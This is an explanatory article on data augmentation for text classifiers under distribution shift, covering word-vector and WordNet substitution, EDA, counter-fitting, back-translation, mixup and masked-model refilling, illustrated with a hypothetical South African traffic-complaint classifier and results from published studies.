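# Data augmentation for text classifiers under distribution shift: how word substitution and paraphrase work, and how much robustness they add

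## How text classifiers fail when language changes, and why altered training text was proposed

A text classifier is a statistical model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text. Examples include spam filters, programs that sort product reviews into positive and negative, and programs that route letters to the right department of a city council. Builders usually fit a classifier to a training set, a collection of texts that people have labelled by hand. Accuracy often falls under distribution shift, when later texts differ from the training set in vocabulary, subject, style or the meaning of the words. Data augmentation is a remedy that takes relatively little work. The builder adds altered copies of the labelled texts to the training set, with a word swapped or a sentence paraphrased, and normally keeps the original label. It is much easier to show that these copies help with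 texts like those in the training set than to show that they help with texts that differ from it.

### What a classifier learns from labelled text

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest methods, makes it easy to see what a text classifier learns from its training set. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), explains that the method treats a text as an unordered collection of words. From the training set it calculates the share of texts that carry each label, P(c), and the relative frequency of each word under each label, P(w|c). For a new text, it multiplies P(c) by the P(w|c) of every word and returns the label with the largest product. The chapter's worked example trains on three negative and two positive film reviews, all tiny, and classifies the text "predictable with no fun". The method labels it negative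 because the product is 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive. The calculation leaves out "with" because the word occurs in none of the five reviews, and the standard practice is to drop unknown words.

Logistic regression learns a weight for each feature of the text, adds up the weights of the features present, and converts the sum into a probability. In a sentiment task, "awesome" would be expected to have a high positive weight and "abysmal" a very negative one (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*). Many newer classifiers start instead from a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. The builder adds an output layer for the labels and continues training on the labelled set. The unlabelled text may include words that the labelled set lacks, but the model still learns the link between words and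 labels from the labelled examples.

Another option is to skip training and ask a large language model for the label. Jurafsky and Martin note that such models may invent things and may be unable to explain their choice. They describe supervised training as the most common approach.

Pretraining has not removed the problem. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a widely used pretrained model, to sort texts into human-written, machine-written and mixed. It correctly labelled 93.7% of test texts from the domains in its training set, but 72.7% of those from a domain outside that set. (A domain is one source of text, such as a product category, a website or a hospital.) Some extra training on labelled texts from the new domain raised accuracy there to 91.5%. In a related test on human-or-machine detection, when the detector was wrong, it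 often gave human writing from new domains a near-certain probability of being machine-written.

### A traffic-complaint classifier goes abroad

Suppose a South African municipality buys a classifier that was trained to sort traffic complaints for a British city under labels such as "signal fault", "illegal parking" and "pavement obstruction". One of the first complaints reads, "A bakkie has been blocking my gate since Friday." The entry *bakkie, noun* in the Dictionary of South African English (DSAE) defines the word as a light truck or pickup, and gives an older sense of a bowl or small container. None of the British training complaints contains the word, so a naive Bayes classifier ignores it and uses the remaining words. Here, "blocking my gate" may be enough to choose the right label.

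The next complaint reads: "The robot at the corner has been dead since Friday." In South Africa a robot is a traffic light, and the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary gives the example "Turn left at the first robot." If the British training set contains a handful of complaints about delivery robots stranded on the pavement, all labelled "pavement obstruction", the classifier will have learned to associate "robot" with that label, which is wrong for this complaint. A familiar word with another meaning gives the classifier false evidence, rather than just less evidence as an unknown word would, so the classifier can be wrong with high confidence.

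### Three kinds of shift

Write x for a text and y for its correct label. The probability of meeting a given text with a given label, P(x, y), factors in two ways: as P(x) P(y|x), how common the text is times how likely the label is given the text, or as P(y) P(x|y), how common the label is times how likely the text is given the label. Shifts differ in which factor changes. With Q for the distribution in use, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out three cases as follows:

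- covariate shift: P(x) P(y|x) becomes Q(x) P(y|x)
- label shift: P(y) P(x|y) becomes Q(y) P(x|y)
- concept shift: P(x) P(y|x) becomes P(x) Q(y|x)

"Bakkie" is a case of covariate shift. The texts are new, but a competent reader would label them by the same rule as before. A vehicle across somebody's gate is illegal parking, whatever people call the vehicle. But the classifier has estimated this rule only for the kinds of text in its training examples, and it may have relied on something incidental in them. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, give the example of the review "Jonny's movies are great". The word "great" justifies the positive label, but a model may also associate the label with "Jonny" and then misjudge the same praise for Cathy's movies. "Jonny" is a spurious feature, a property of the text that occurs with the label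 in training but may not do so in use.

Label shift changes how often each label is correct. Suppose that signal faults make up 10% of the British complaints and, because of power cuts, 40% of the South African ones. Suppose also that the word "dead" occurs in 30% of complaints about signals and 5% of all others, in both countries. Going by that word alone, a British complaint containing "dead" concerns a signal with probability 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.045) = 0.4. For a South African complaint, the probability is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.03) = 0.8. The difference in label frequencies alone has changed the best guess. P(y|x) therefore changes under label shift too, as the table of shifts in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also records. Label shift differs from concept shift because P(x|y), the way people write about each kind of complaint, stays the same.

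"Robot" is a case of concept shift: the same sentence deserves one label in Leeds and another in Durban. Product reviews supply a neater instance in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), where "it doesn't run" is bad news about software and good news about mascara. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* ranks this as the hardest shift for any learner, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between texts and labels. That seems right. If every label in a two-label task simply switched places, the better classifier in the old setting would be the worse one in the new. The usual ways out bring in outside information, either through further training on labelled texts from the new setting or through a marker of the setting in the input. With "South Africa" attached to each complaint, "robot" no longer has to mean one thing everywhere. (A warning about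 names: *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses "label shift" for what is here called concept shift.)

Real changes rarely involve only one of the listed types of shift. The South African municipality has new words, old words with new meanings and a different mix of complaints, all at the same time. Researchers commonly treat a change of domain as covariate shift, although it often changes P(y|x) as well.

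Language varies with register, the style suited to a setting, as well as with geography. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, contrast the formal language of academic papers with the non-standard spelling of online reviews. The complaint classifier would face a similar change if a city stopped taking letters ("I wish to report a defective signal") and opened a messaging line ("lights r out AGAIN"). Language also changes over time, as "robot" shows. According to DSAE's *robot, noun*, the traffic-light sense once existed in British English too but is now obsolete there; the travel writer H. V. Morton remarked in 1948 that England had long since dropped it. A classifier trained on British complaints from the years when the sense was current would make mistakes on British complaints today.

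Such shifts also affect much larger models. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on real requests from one period, user group or place and tested them on requests from another. The task was following instructions, not classification. A separate language model judged their answers against those of a model fine-tuned on requests from the test setting. The models fine-tuned on a different setting lost 73% of these comparisons on average. The study also measured the overlap between sets of requests, with values near 0 meaning little overlap. Sets from different periods averaged 0.54, while sets from different places averaged only 0.05.

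### Scarce labels and the promise of altered copies

The simplest remedy for all three kinds of shift is to label texts from the new setting and train on them, as Shen and colleagues did to bring accuracy back to 91.5%. This is expensive because someone has to read and label each text, then repeat the work for the next city and perhaps the next decade. In *Improving short text classification through global augmentation methods*, Marivate and Sefara (2019) list tasks where labels are hard to get, including spotting fake news, sorting feedback on government services and coordinating help in emergencies. They observe that a large organisation can pay for labelling, while a smaller one tends to have both less data and less money to label it.

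Augmentation makes new training examples by altering texts that are already labelled. From "A van is blocking my drive", labelled "illegal parking", a program can make "A lorry is blocking my drive" or "There is a van across my drive" and keep the label without anyone rereading the text. The idea came from image classification, where altering the training pictures was already routine. Small changes are more likely to make the label wrong in text than in pictures. For example, replacing "didn't" with "really" turns "I didn't like this movie" into "I really like this movie". Augmentation therefore depends on label preservation, the condition that the old label is still correct for the altered text.

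Augmentation gives more training examples for the same money, which would be reason enough to try it. Marivate and Sefara also wanted to use classifiers beyond the distribution of their training texts. They proposed altering the input to make the model "more robust to slight changes in the input distribution", and named geography and the evolution of language as possible causes of such changes.

Read literally, this claim covers only small changes in P(x). It applies to "bakkie", because a classifier that has seen vans, lorries and pickups in otherwise identical complaints may come to rely less on the noun and more on the blocked gate. It does not apply to "robot", because a program that replaces "robot" with "android" in a British complaint and keeps the label "pavement obstruction" only teaches the British meaning again. Even under covariate shift, the benefit depends on whether the variety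 in the British complaints resembles the variety in South African ones.

### Two accuracies and the gap between them

Testing whether altered training text makes a classifier more robust requires two measurements. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct labels on unseen texts from the same source as the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct labels on texts from a different source, period, register or place. The robustness gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy for the same model; it was 21 points for Shen and colleagues' detector. The invented figures below show what may happen to the complaint classifier under ordinary training, which only minimises average error on the training set, and under three other methods.

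| Training | ID accuracy (British) | OOD accuracy (South African) | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
| Method A | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
| Method B | 88% | 74% | 14 points |
| Method C | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Method A is useful in Durban, where four more complaints in every hundred now reach the right desk. It improves the British results by the same amount, so the gap is unchanged. The classifier has become better in general but is just as sensitive to the change of country. Method B also adds four points in Durban but none in Britain, as one would expect of a method that acts on the shift itself. OOD accuracy alone does not distinguish A from B. Ranking the methods by the gap alone would put method C first, although it makes the British results worse and does not improve Durban's.

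Cases like C occur in practice. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) compared models on sentiment in reviews from several domains, using F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Orca-7b, a language model given only a few examples in its prompt, averaged 80.9 when the examples came from the test domain and 79.2 when they came from another. The best fine-tuned classifier averaged 95.5 and 91.7 in the same two settings. Its score fell more than twice as much, but it is still the better choice in both.

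Averages can also obscure large losses. Across the six review domains in the same study, a large RoBERTa model lost about 3 points on average when the domain changed, but almost 14 in the worst pairing. A single OOD test set may therefore make a model look more or less robust than it is.

A wide gap between a model's scores on its own domain and on a new one can also arise because the new domain is harder, as Calderon and colleagues show with a thought experiment. A model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others. A model trained on the first of these others would score 80 there, so the original model falls 5 points short of what was achievable. A model trained on the second would score only 70 there, so the original model does better, and its 15-point gap reflects a harder domain. They recommend reporting the "target drop", the shortfall against a model trained on the target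 domain, alongside the ordinary gap. Computing it requires labelled target texts, which users of augmentation lack. Comparing two training methods on the same OOD test set largely avoids the problem, since the texts are equally hard for both.

Marivate and Sefara did not run that comparison. They split each of their three datasets into training and validation texts, so the improvements they reported are in in-distribution performance.

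## Replacing words with similar words

Marivate and Sefara's main method is global substitution, which replaces a word with one used similarly across a whole corpus, regardless of the surrounding sentence. The method uses word vectors rather than a dictionary. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program such as word2vec or GloVe computes for a word from the words that occur near it in a large body of unlabelled text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

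### From a word to its neighbours

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To make an altered copy of a text, Marivate and Sefara's program does the following:

1. Pick a word of the text at random.
2. Look up its neighbours, the words with the highest cosine similarity to it.
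3. Draw one neighbour at random, with a chance proportional to its similarity.
4. Put the neighbour in place of the original word and keep the label.

In their own illustration, "The stories are good" becomes "The films are good".

Suppose the program works on the British complaint "A van is blocking my drive", labelled "illegal parking", and picks "van". Suppose also that it looks up ten neighbours, the default in gobbli, a Python library that includes the same method. With invented similarities, the draw might look like this:

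| Neighbour of "van" | Cosine similarity | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|
| lorry | 0.78 | 11.3% |
| truck | 0.76 | 11.0% |
| minivan | 0.73 | 10.6% |
| pickup | 0.71 | 10.3% |
| bakkie | 0.69 | 10.0% |
| car | 0.68 | 9.9% |
| minibus | 0.67 | 9.7% |
| vehicle | 0.64 | 9.3% |
| trailer | 0.62 | 9.0% |
| motorbike | 0.62 | 9.0% |

Weighting by similarity has very little effect here. A word's nearest neighbours tend to have similar cosines, so the method picks "trailer" almost as often as "lorry". The length of the list matters more because it determines which words are available.

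Programs also differ in how many words they replace. To train a classifier for tweets about annoying behaviour, Wang and Yang (2015) replaced every word with one of its five nearest neighbours. The tweet "Being late is terrible", labelled "punctuality", became "Be behind are bad". The new tweet is ungrammatical, but that does little harm to a classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words.

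### How often a new word appears

A classifier can learn about "bakkie" from altered copies only if the word turns up in some of them. Let each copy contain one swap, let each text have 13 words (the average for one of Marivate and Sefara's sets of tweets), and let the program make five copies of each text. If 200 complaints contain "van" once each, the expected number of copies with "bakkie" is

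200 texts × 5 copies × 1/13 × 1/10 ≈ 7.7

The chance of picking "van" is 1/13, and the chance of then drawing "bakkie" is 1/10. With 20 such complaints instead of 200, the expected number of copies with "bakkie" is 0.77, and there is a 46% chance that no copy contains it. Substitution therefore introduces new words most reliably where the labelled set already has many examples of the old ones. Limiting the choice to nouns and verbs helps. If a text has four of them, the 200 complaints yield 25 copies with "bakkie".

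The new word appears with the same labels as the word it replaces. Suppose "bakkie" replaces "van" in copies of the training complaints. If three quarters of the "van" complaints are labelled "illegal parking" and the rest "pavement obstruction", the "bakkie" copies will split in about the same way. This gives a naive Bayes classifier information about a word it would otherwise ignore. A neural network that takes word vectors as its input gains less, because the vector for "bakkie" is already close to the vector for "van". If the same vectors were used to choose the substitutions, the copies mostly repeat information the input already contains.

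Word substitution cannot introduce a word that is missing from the corpus used to compute the vectors. Vectors computed from British newspapers may not include the South African word "bakkie", and vectors from 2015 do not include words coined since. gobbli's code also leaves a word unchanged if the vectors do not include it. Spelling mistakes and local slang are likely to be missing, although they may be what a builder most wants to vary.

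Whether substitution helps can depend on the corpus used to train the word vectors. Wang and Yang tried three sets of vectors when classifying tweets into 60 categories. Without augmentation, a classifier using only individual words reached an F1 of 0.341. Vectors from 53 million words of Urban Dictionary, a website of slang definitions, raised this to 0.344, vectors from 51 million words of tweets to 0.358, and vectors from 100 billion words of Google News to 0.365. Google News resembled tweets the least but did best, probably because it was about two thousand times larger than the other two. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) lists results by Rizos and colleagues on detecting hate speech, where the Google News vectors lowered F1 by 3.3 points despite the size of their corpus. Vectors from Wikipedia raised it by 1.0 point, and vectors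 from a corpus of hate speech lowered it by 22.7.

### Synonyms from a thesaurus

A thesaurus can supply the substitutes instead. WordNet, a hand-built database of English, groups nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms, with one set for each meaning. In Marivate and Sefara's WordNet variant, a part-of-speech tagger (a program that marks each word as a noun, verb and so on) first finds the verbs and nouns. The program then draws the number of words to replace, r, and the rank of the synonym to use, s, from geometric distributions with p = 0.5:

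P(r) ∝ pʳ and P(s) ∝ pˢ

If counting starts at one, the program replaces one word half of the time, two words a quarter of the time and three words an eighth, provided the text has enough verbs and nouns. It likewise picks the first synonym on the list half of the time and the fifth about 3% of the time. This favors the top synonyms much more than the nearly even draw from word vectors does, and it brings in fewer unusual words.

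One synonym replacement scheme comes from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), which used a thesaurus derived from WordNet that ranks synonyms by closeness to a word's most common meaning. Across the datasets that Bayer and colleagues list for this method, accuracy changed by less than 0.7 points in either direction. Kobayashi (2018), in *Contextual Augmentation*, likewise found almost no effect on mean accuracy over six datasets, even after tuning the replacement rate on validation data. Synonym replacement changed mean accuracy from 77.53% to 77.50% for a convolutional network and from 77.43% to 77.40% for a recurrent network.

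WordNet synonyms are also the basis of EDA, short for "easy data augmentation", a popular set of simple edits. For each copy, Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, apply one of four operations, chosen at random. An invented example shows what each does to "A van is blocking my drive":

| Operation | What the program does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replaces n words with random synonyms | A van is obstructing my drive |
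| Random insertion | Inserts a synonym of a random word at a random place, n times | A van is blocking obstructing my drive |
| Random swap | Exchanges two random words, n times | A drive is blocking my van |
| Random deletion | Deletes each word with probability p | A van blocking drive |

Replacement and insertion skip stop words, which are very common words such as "a" and "is". Because a long text can tolerate more edits than a short one, the number of edits is n = αl, where l is the length of the text. A 30-word news item therefore gets three edits at α = 0.1. For deletion, the probability p equals α. Wei and Zou recommend α = 0.05 with 16 copies per text for a training set of 500 texts, and α = 0.1 with four copies for 5,000 texts or more. Wei and Zou report gains mainly on small training sets, and they found that large values of α hurt accuracy, especially with deletion.

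### Global and contextual substitution

Word vectors of this kind give a word the same neighbours in every context, so "drive" has the same neighbours in "blocking my drive", "a ten-minute drive" and "a charity drive". Contextual substitution uses a language model to predict which words could fill the gap in a particular sentence, so the candidates change with the sentence.

Kobayashi compares WordNet synonyms with a language model's substitutes, using the film review "the actors are fantastic". WordNet's synonyms for "actor" include "thespian" and "histrion", which few reviewers would write. A language model can produce "characters", "movies", "stories" or "songs". None of these is a synonym of "actors", but each makes a natural sentence that is still positive. A substitute used for augmentation has to leave the label correct, but it can change the meaning of the sentence. This allows a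 wider choice of words, which gives the classifier more varied examples to learn from.

Global substitution takes less computation, since a program can find each word's neighbours once and reuse them for every text. It can also work for a language that has plenty of unlabelled text but no thesaurus, which is partly why it appealed to Marivate and Sefara. Mahamud, Lee and Samsten (2022) chose word2vec for Swedish for this reason in *Distributional Data Augmentation Methods for Low Resource Language*. They also point out that a corpus contains inflected forms, so a plural can have plural neighbours, whereas a dictionary lists words in their base form.

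### When the old label no longer fits

A word's neighbours often include its opposite. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, such as "the food was good" and "the food was bad", so they get similar vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in a widely used set of GloVe vectors as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", two of which have the opposite meaning. For "east", the list begins with "west", "north" and "south".

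How much harm this does depends on the labels. If a complaint says that the lights on the east side of a junction are dead, changing "east" to "west" leaves the label "signal fault" correct. In sentiment classification, changing "good" to "bad" in a positive review produces a mislabelled example. By the earlier arithmetic, 200 positive reviews containing "good" would yield about eight such copies, and original negative reviews containing "bad" would probably outnumber them many times over. But if the opposite were a rarer word that occurs in none of the labelled reviews, such as "shoddy", every example of it would come from augmentation. If those copies all came from positive reviews, all of their labels would be wrong. The original examples can't correct such errors for new words, which are the words that augmentation is meant to teach.

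Words with several meanings are another source of wrong labels. WordNet groups synonyms into sets by meaning, but a program that doesn't identify which meaning applies may take a synonym from the wrong set. In Wei and Zou's example of synonym replacement, the "back roads of life" become the "backward road of life". Kobayashi notes that "actor" also belongs to a set with "doer" and "worker". Ordinary word vectors give each spelling a single vector that blends all the uses of the word in the corpus. In the complaint "The signal has been dead since Friday", "dead" might be replaced with "deceased" or "wounded".

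EDA's other operations can also change a text's meaning. Bayer and colleagues give the example of a review whose writer did not like the film but thought the popcorn was good. A random swap can move "not" from the clause about the film to the clause about the popcorn, so that the review praises the film.

Wei and Zou tried to check whether altered sentences keep their correct labels. They trained a recurrent network on unaltered texts about the pros and cons of products, then ran each test sentence and nine altered versions of it through the network. When they plotted the network's internal representations in two dimensions, the altered sentences lay close to their originals, so Wei and Zou concluded that most labels were still correct. This is weak evidence, because a network that gives little weight to "not" would also represent a sentence much like its original when the alteration had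 reversed its meaning. Having people label a sample of the altered sentences would be a more direct test.

### Repairs

Mrkšić and colleagues move the vectors themselves. Their method, counter-fitting, starts from finished vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms (opposites). With the distance between two words defined as d = 1 − cos, it minimises the sum of three penalties:

- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes them apart until their vectors are at right angles
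- for each pair of synonyms, max(0, d), which pulls them together
- for each word and its original neighbours, max(0, d_new − d_old), which limits how far neighbours drift apart

If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine of 0.7, for example, their distance is 0.3 and the pair adds a penalty of 0.7. With 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms, the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. The neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a test that compares similarity scores with human ratings of word pairs, the rank correlation of the GloVe vectors rose from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet's antonyms alone raised it to 0.52. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes a later method, ATTRACT-REPEL, which also takes into account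 how moving a pair affects its relation to other words.

Better similarity scores do not guarantee better classifiers. According to Bayer and colleagues, Li, Cohn and Baldwin got mixed results with substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, partly because the vectors offered far fewer replacements. Counter-fitting also needs lists of synonyms and antonyms, which are unlikely to exist for a language without a thesaurus. It can also remove useful variety. The original neighbours of "British" included "American" and "Australian", but after counter-fitting they were "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain". The original list may well be better for a classifier that will be used on text from other countries.

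A simpler precaution is to restrict which words the program may replace. Mahamud and colleagues compared a Swedish version of EDA, which took its substitutes from word2vec, with a method that replaces only nouns with other nouns. They measured the cosine similarity between each altered sentence and its original, using vectors from BERT, a pretrained model. On a dataset of opinions, 40.3% of the EDA copies scored below 0.9, compared with 14.8% of the noun copies. The EDA copies also contained swaps, insertions and deletions, so the difference is not due to the noun filter alone.

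The restricted method also did better on classifier scores. When Mahamud and colleagues trained on ten different fractions of the opinion data, replacing nouns gave a higher F1 than no augmentation at seven sizes, while EDA did so at only two. On all of the data, however, both did worse than no augmentation (0.71 for nouns and 0.63 for EDA, against 0.74). Replacing only nouns is sensible for sentiment because adjectives and adverbs usually carry the opinion. It would work poorly for sorting complaints by subject, where a noun such as "pavement" may decide the label.

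Guo, Han and Huang (2022), in *Selective Text Augmentation with Word Roles for Low-Resource Text Classification*, tie the choice to the labels. They score each word in two ways. One score is the cosine similarity between the word and the name of the label. The other measures how strongly the word goes with the label y in the training set, compared with all other labels ȳ:

wllr(w, y) = p(w|y) log( p(w|y) / p(w|ȳ) )

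High and low values on the two scores give four roles. The examples come from 100 postings to internet discussion groups, under the label "electronics":

| Role | Goes with the label in training | Close to the label in meaning | Examples | May be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Yes | Yes | transistor, circuit | No |
| Venture | Yes | No | sufficient, signature | Yes |
| Bonus | No | Yes | computer, systems | Yes |
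| Trivial | No | No | had, were | Yes |

Venture words are likely to be spurious features. For example, "signature" happened to be common in the postings about electronics, but its presence is no reason to think a new posting is about electronics. The method may replace or delete venture words, but it never inserts synonyms of them. Another operation, positive selection, builds a new text from the gold words, with a few trivial words and punctuation marks between them.

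With 50 labelled examples, Guo and colleagues' full method averaged 64.8% accuracy over five datasets, compared with 59.8% for EDA with word2vec neighbours and 52.0% without augmentation. But choosing words by role made almost no difference to the accuracy of replacement. When they tested each operation separately on three of the datasets, selective replacement averaged 41.0% and random replacement 41.8% with 50 examples, and 56.1% and 55.7% with 100. Positive selection, which reduces a text to its most informative words, reached 48.5% with 50 examples, well above every other operation, so it appears to account for most of the method's benefit.

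Protecting gold words also has a drawback under distribution shift. If "van" is a gold word for "illegal parking", the program never replaces it with "bakkie". It can insert "bakkie" elsewhere in the text as a neighbour of "van", but "van" remains. The augmented data therefore does little to train a classifier that relies on "van" to recognise the same complaint without it.

### Marivate and Sefara's experiment

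Marivate and Sefara compared substitution from word vectors, substitution from WordNet, round-trip translation (translating a text into another language and back) and a method called mixup. They used three English datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Source of the labels | Average words | Training / validation texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News articles | Existing categories | 31 | 10,000 / 10,000 |
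| Sentiment 140 | Tweets, positive or negative | Automatic and noisy | 13 | 100,000 / 10,000 |
| Hate Speech | Tweets | People | 14 | 2,000 / 2,000 |

The plot for logistic regression on Sentiment 140 gives 10,000 training texts, not 100,000. The word vectors came from Wikipedia for news and from Twitter for tweets.

They trained two kinds of classifier. One was logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which count how often a word occurs in a text and give less weight to words that occur in many texts. The other was a neural network with a recurrent layer, a convolutional layer and three other layers, which received each word as a GloVe vector. They ran each experiment five times.

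Marivate and Sefara repeated the original texts six times when they trained without augmentation, a control that many studies of augmentation lack. Five altered copies plus the original make a training set six times as large, so without this control a gain could come simply from training on more examples in each pass through the data.

Mixup works on numbers instead of words. It takes two training examples, with input vectors X₁ and X₂ and label vectors y₁ and y₂, and blends them:

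X̂ = λX₁ + (1 − λ)X₂

ŷ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

A label vector has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for each of the others. With λ = 0.9, blending an "illegal parking" complaint with a "signal fault" complaint gives an input that is nine tenths the first and one tenth the second, and a label vector with 0.9 for "illegal parking" and 0.1 for "signal fault". No readable text corresponds to this mixture. The program draws each new λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, here with α = 0.2. About two thirds of the draws fall within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, so most blends are close to one of the two originals. Because mixup acts on the numerical form of the texts during training, it can be combined with either kind of substitution.

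On AG News, substitution from WordNet and substitution from word vectors both lowered the validation error of logistic regression, and adding mixup lowered it further. For the neural network, WordNet substitution with mixup gave the lowest error. Marivate and Sefara attribute this to the formal language of news, for which WordNet has suitable synonyms. On Sentiment 140, substitution from word vectors did well compared with WordNet, and mixup again helped the network when combined with a substitution method. Marivate and Sefara could not run mixup with logistic regression on this dataset because it required too much computation. On Hate Speech, the smallest dataset, mixup gave good results with both classifiers.

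These results appear as curves, without a table of final errors. Bayer and colleagues report that, without mixup, WordNet substitution changed the neural network's accuracy by about +0.4 points on AG News, 0 on Sentiment 140 and −0.8 on Hate Speech. For word-vector substitution, the changes were about 0, +0.5 and −0.3, in the same order. Augmentation helped most clearly by reducing overfitting, where a model fits its training texts more closely while its predictions on new ones get worse. On AG News, both kinds of substitution slowed the rise in validation loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Mixup had the largest effect on both AG News and Sentiment 140.

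Marivate and Sefara also tested whether ten copies work better than five, using logistic regression. The errors below are shares of validation texts with the wrong label:

| Dataset and substitution method | Original training texts | Error with 5 copies | Error with 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, WordNet | 1,000 | 0.1824 | 0.1809 |
| AG News, WordNet | 10,000 | 0.12136 | 0.121 |
| Sentiment 140, word vectors | 10,000 | 0.25434 | 0.25764 |

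Doubling the copies of 1,000 news articles lowered the error by 0.15 percentage points. Using ten times as many real articles lowered it by about 6 points. On Sentiment 140, the error rose slightly with more copies, which Marivate and Sefara attribute to noise from word2vec. The small differences from adding copies could easily be due to chance, but they give little reason to expect that more copies can replace more labelled texts.

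All of these errors are in-distribution, so the study did not test robustness to the changes in geography and language that motivated it. Sentiment 140 has a separate test set labelled by people, but Marivate and Sefara split the original data instead. Even where validation error fell, accuracy on South African complaints could have improved, stayed the same or worsened.

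## Rewriting whole sentences

Word substitution leaves the frame of a sentence alone. It can turn "A van is blocking my drive" into "A lorry is blocking my drive", but never into "I can't get out because of a van". A paraphrase can change word order, grammar and length as well. A program can produce one by translating the text into another language and back, by blanking out words for a language model to refill, or by asking a large language model for a new version. The following British complaint, labelled "illegal parking", can go through all of these (the rewritten versions are invented):

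"some muppet's parked his van across my drive AGAIN, sort it out pls"

### Translating there and back

Round-trip translation, which most papers call back-translation, uses one system to translate English into a second language, the pivot, and another to translate it back. The program gives the resulting English the original label. After a round trip through French, the complaint might read "An idiot has parked his van in front of my driveway again, please sort this out." The label is still correct, and "idiot", "in front of" and "driveway" are new. The method is most likely to go wrong with slang. "Muppet" is British slang for a fool, and a system that translates the word literally may return a complaint about a puppet.

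The choice of pivot language affects how much the text changes. If the pivot is close to English, the systems can often translate almost word for word in both directions, and the original comes back nearly intact. *Exploring multi-task multi-lingual learning of transformer models for hate speech* (2021) reports that sending social media posts through Google Translate changed them minimally in many cases. With a more distant pivot, the systems have to make more choices. Finnish, for instance, has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so "his van" may return as "her van". Using several pivots gives several paraphrases of each text. *Back Translation Survey for Improving Text Augmentation* (2021) examines 108 pivot languages.

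Sampling is another source of variety. A translation system assigns a probability to each candidate for the next word. If it always returns the most probable translation, repeated trips through the same pivot give the same paraphrase. The alternative is to draw words at random according to their probabilities, which a setting called temperature, T, can make more or less even:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

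Suppose the candidates are "blocking" (0.80), "obstructing" (0.15) and "barring" (0.05). At T = 1, the chance that five copies all use "blocking" is 33%. At T = 2, the probabilities become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, and the chance falls to 7%, but bad translations also become more likely.

In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) found that 98–99% of their round-trip translations were valid paraphrases with the right label, but around 80% were duplicates. At that rate, requesting 15 copies yields about three different ones. Cegin et al. suggest adding more pivot languages, at a higher cost.

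The translation system matters at least as much as the pivot. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, sent Reddit comments through ten pivots with each of several systems. They measured the difference in wording between an original A and its paraphrase B by Jaccard dissimilarity:

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the proportion of words in the two texts that occur in only one of them. For the van and lorry sentences above, which share five of seven words, it is 0.29. They also measured similarity in meaning by the cosine between sentence vectors.

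| Method | Difference in wording | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip with DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Round trip with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Round trip with MarianMT | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Round trip with GPT-4-turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Direct paraphrase by GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

More variety in wording generally came with less similarity in meaning. The GPT-4-turbo texts had almost nothing in common with their originals and averaged 21 words instead of 13, so many were probably not paraphrases.

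### Blanking out words and refilling them

Contextual substitution, introduced above with Kobayashi's film review example, now usually relies on a masked language model such as BERT. Such a model learns from unlabelled text to predict missing words from the words on both sides. The program replaces a few random words in a sentence with blanks, fills the blanks with words the model predicts are likely, and keeps the sentence's original label. A related method, contextual insertion, adds blanks between existing words instead, which makes the sentence longer.

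With two blanks, the complaint becomes "some muppet's ____ his ____ across my drive AGAIN, sort it out pls". If the model supplies "left" and "car", the result is a useful training example. But it might equally supply "walked" and "dog", producing a sentence that is just as fluent but no longer describes illegal parking. One remedy is conditional BERT, which is fine-tuned on the labelled texts so that its predictions depend on the label as well as the surrounding words. "Dog" should then become less likely under "illegal parking", provided there are enough labelled complaints to learn from.

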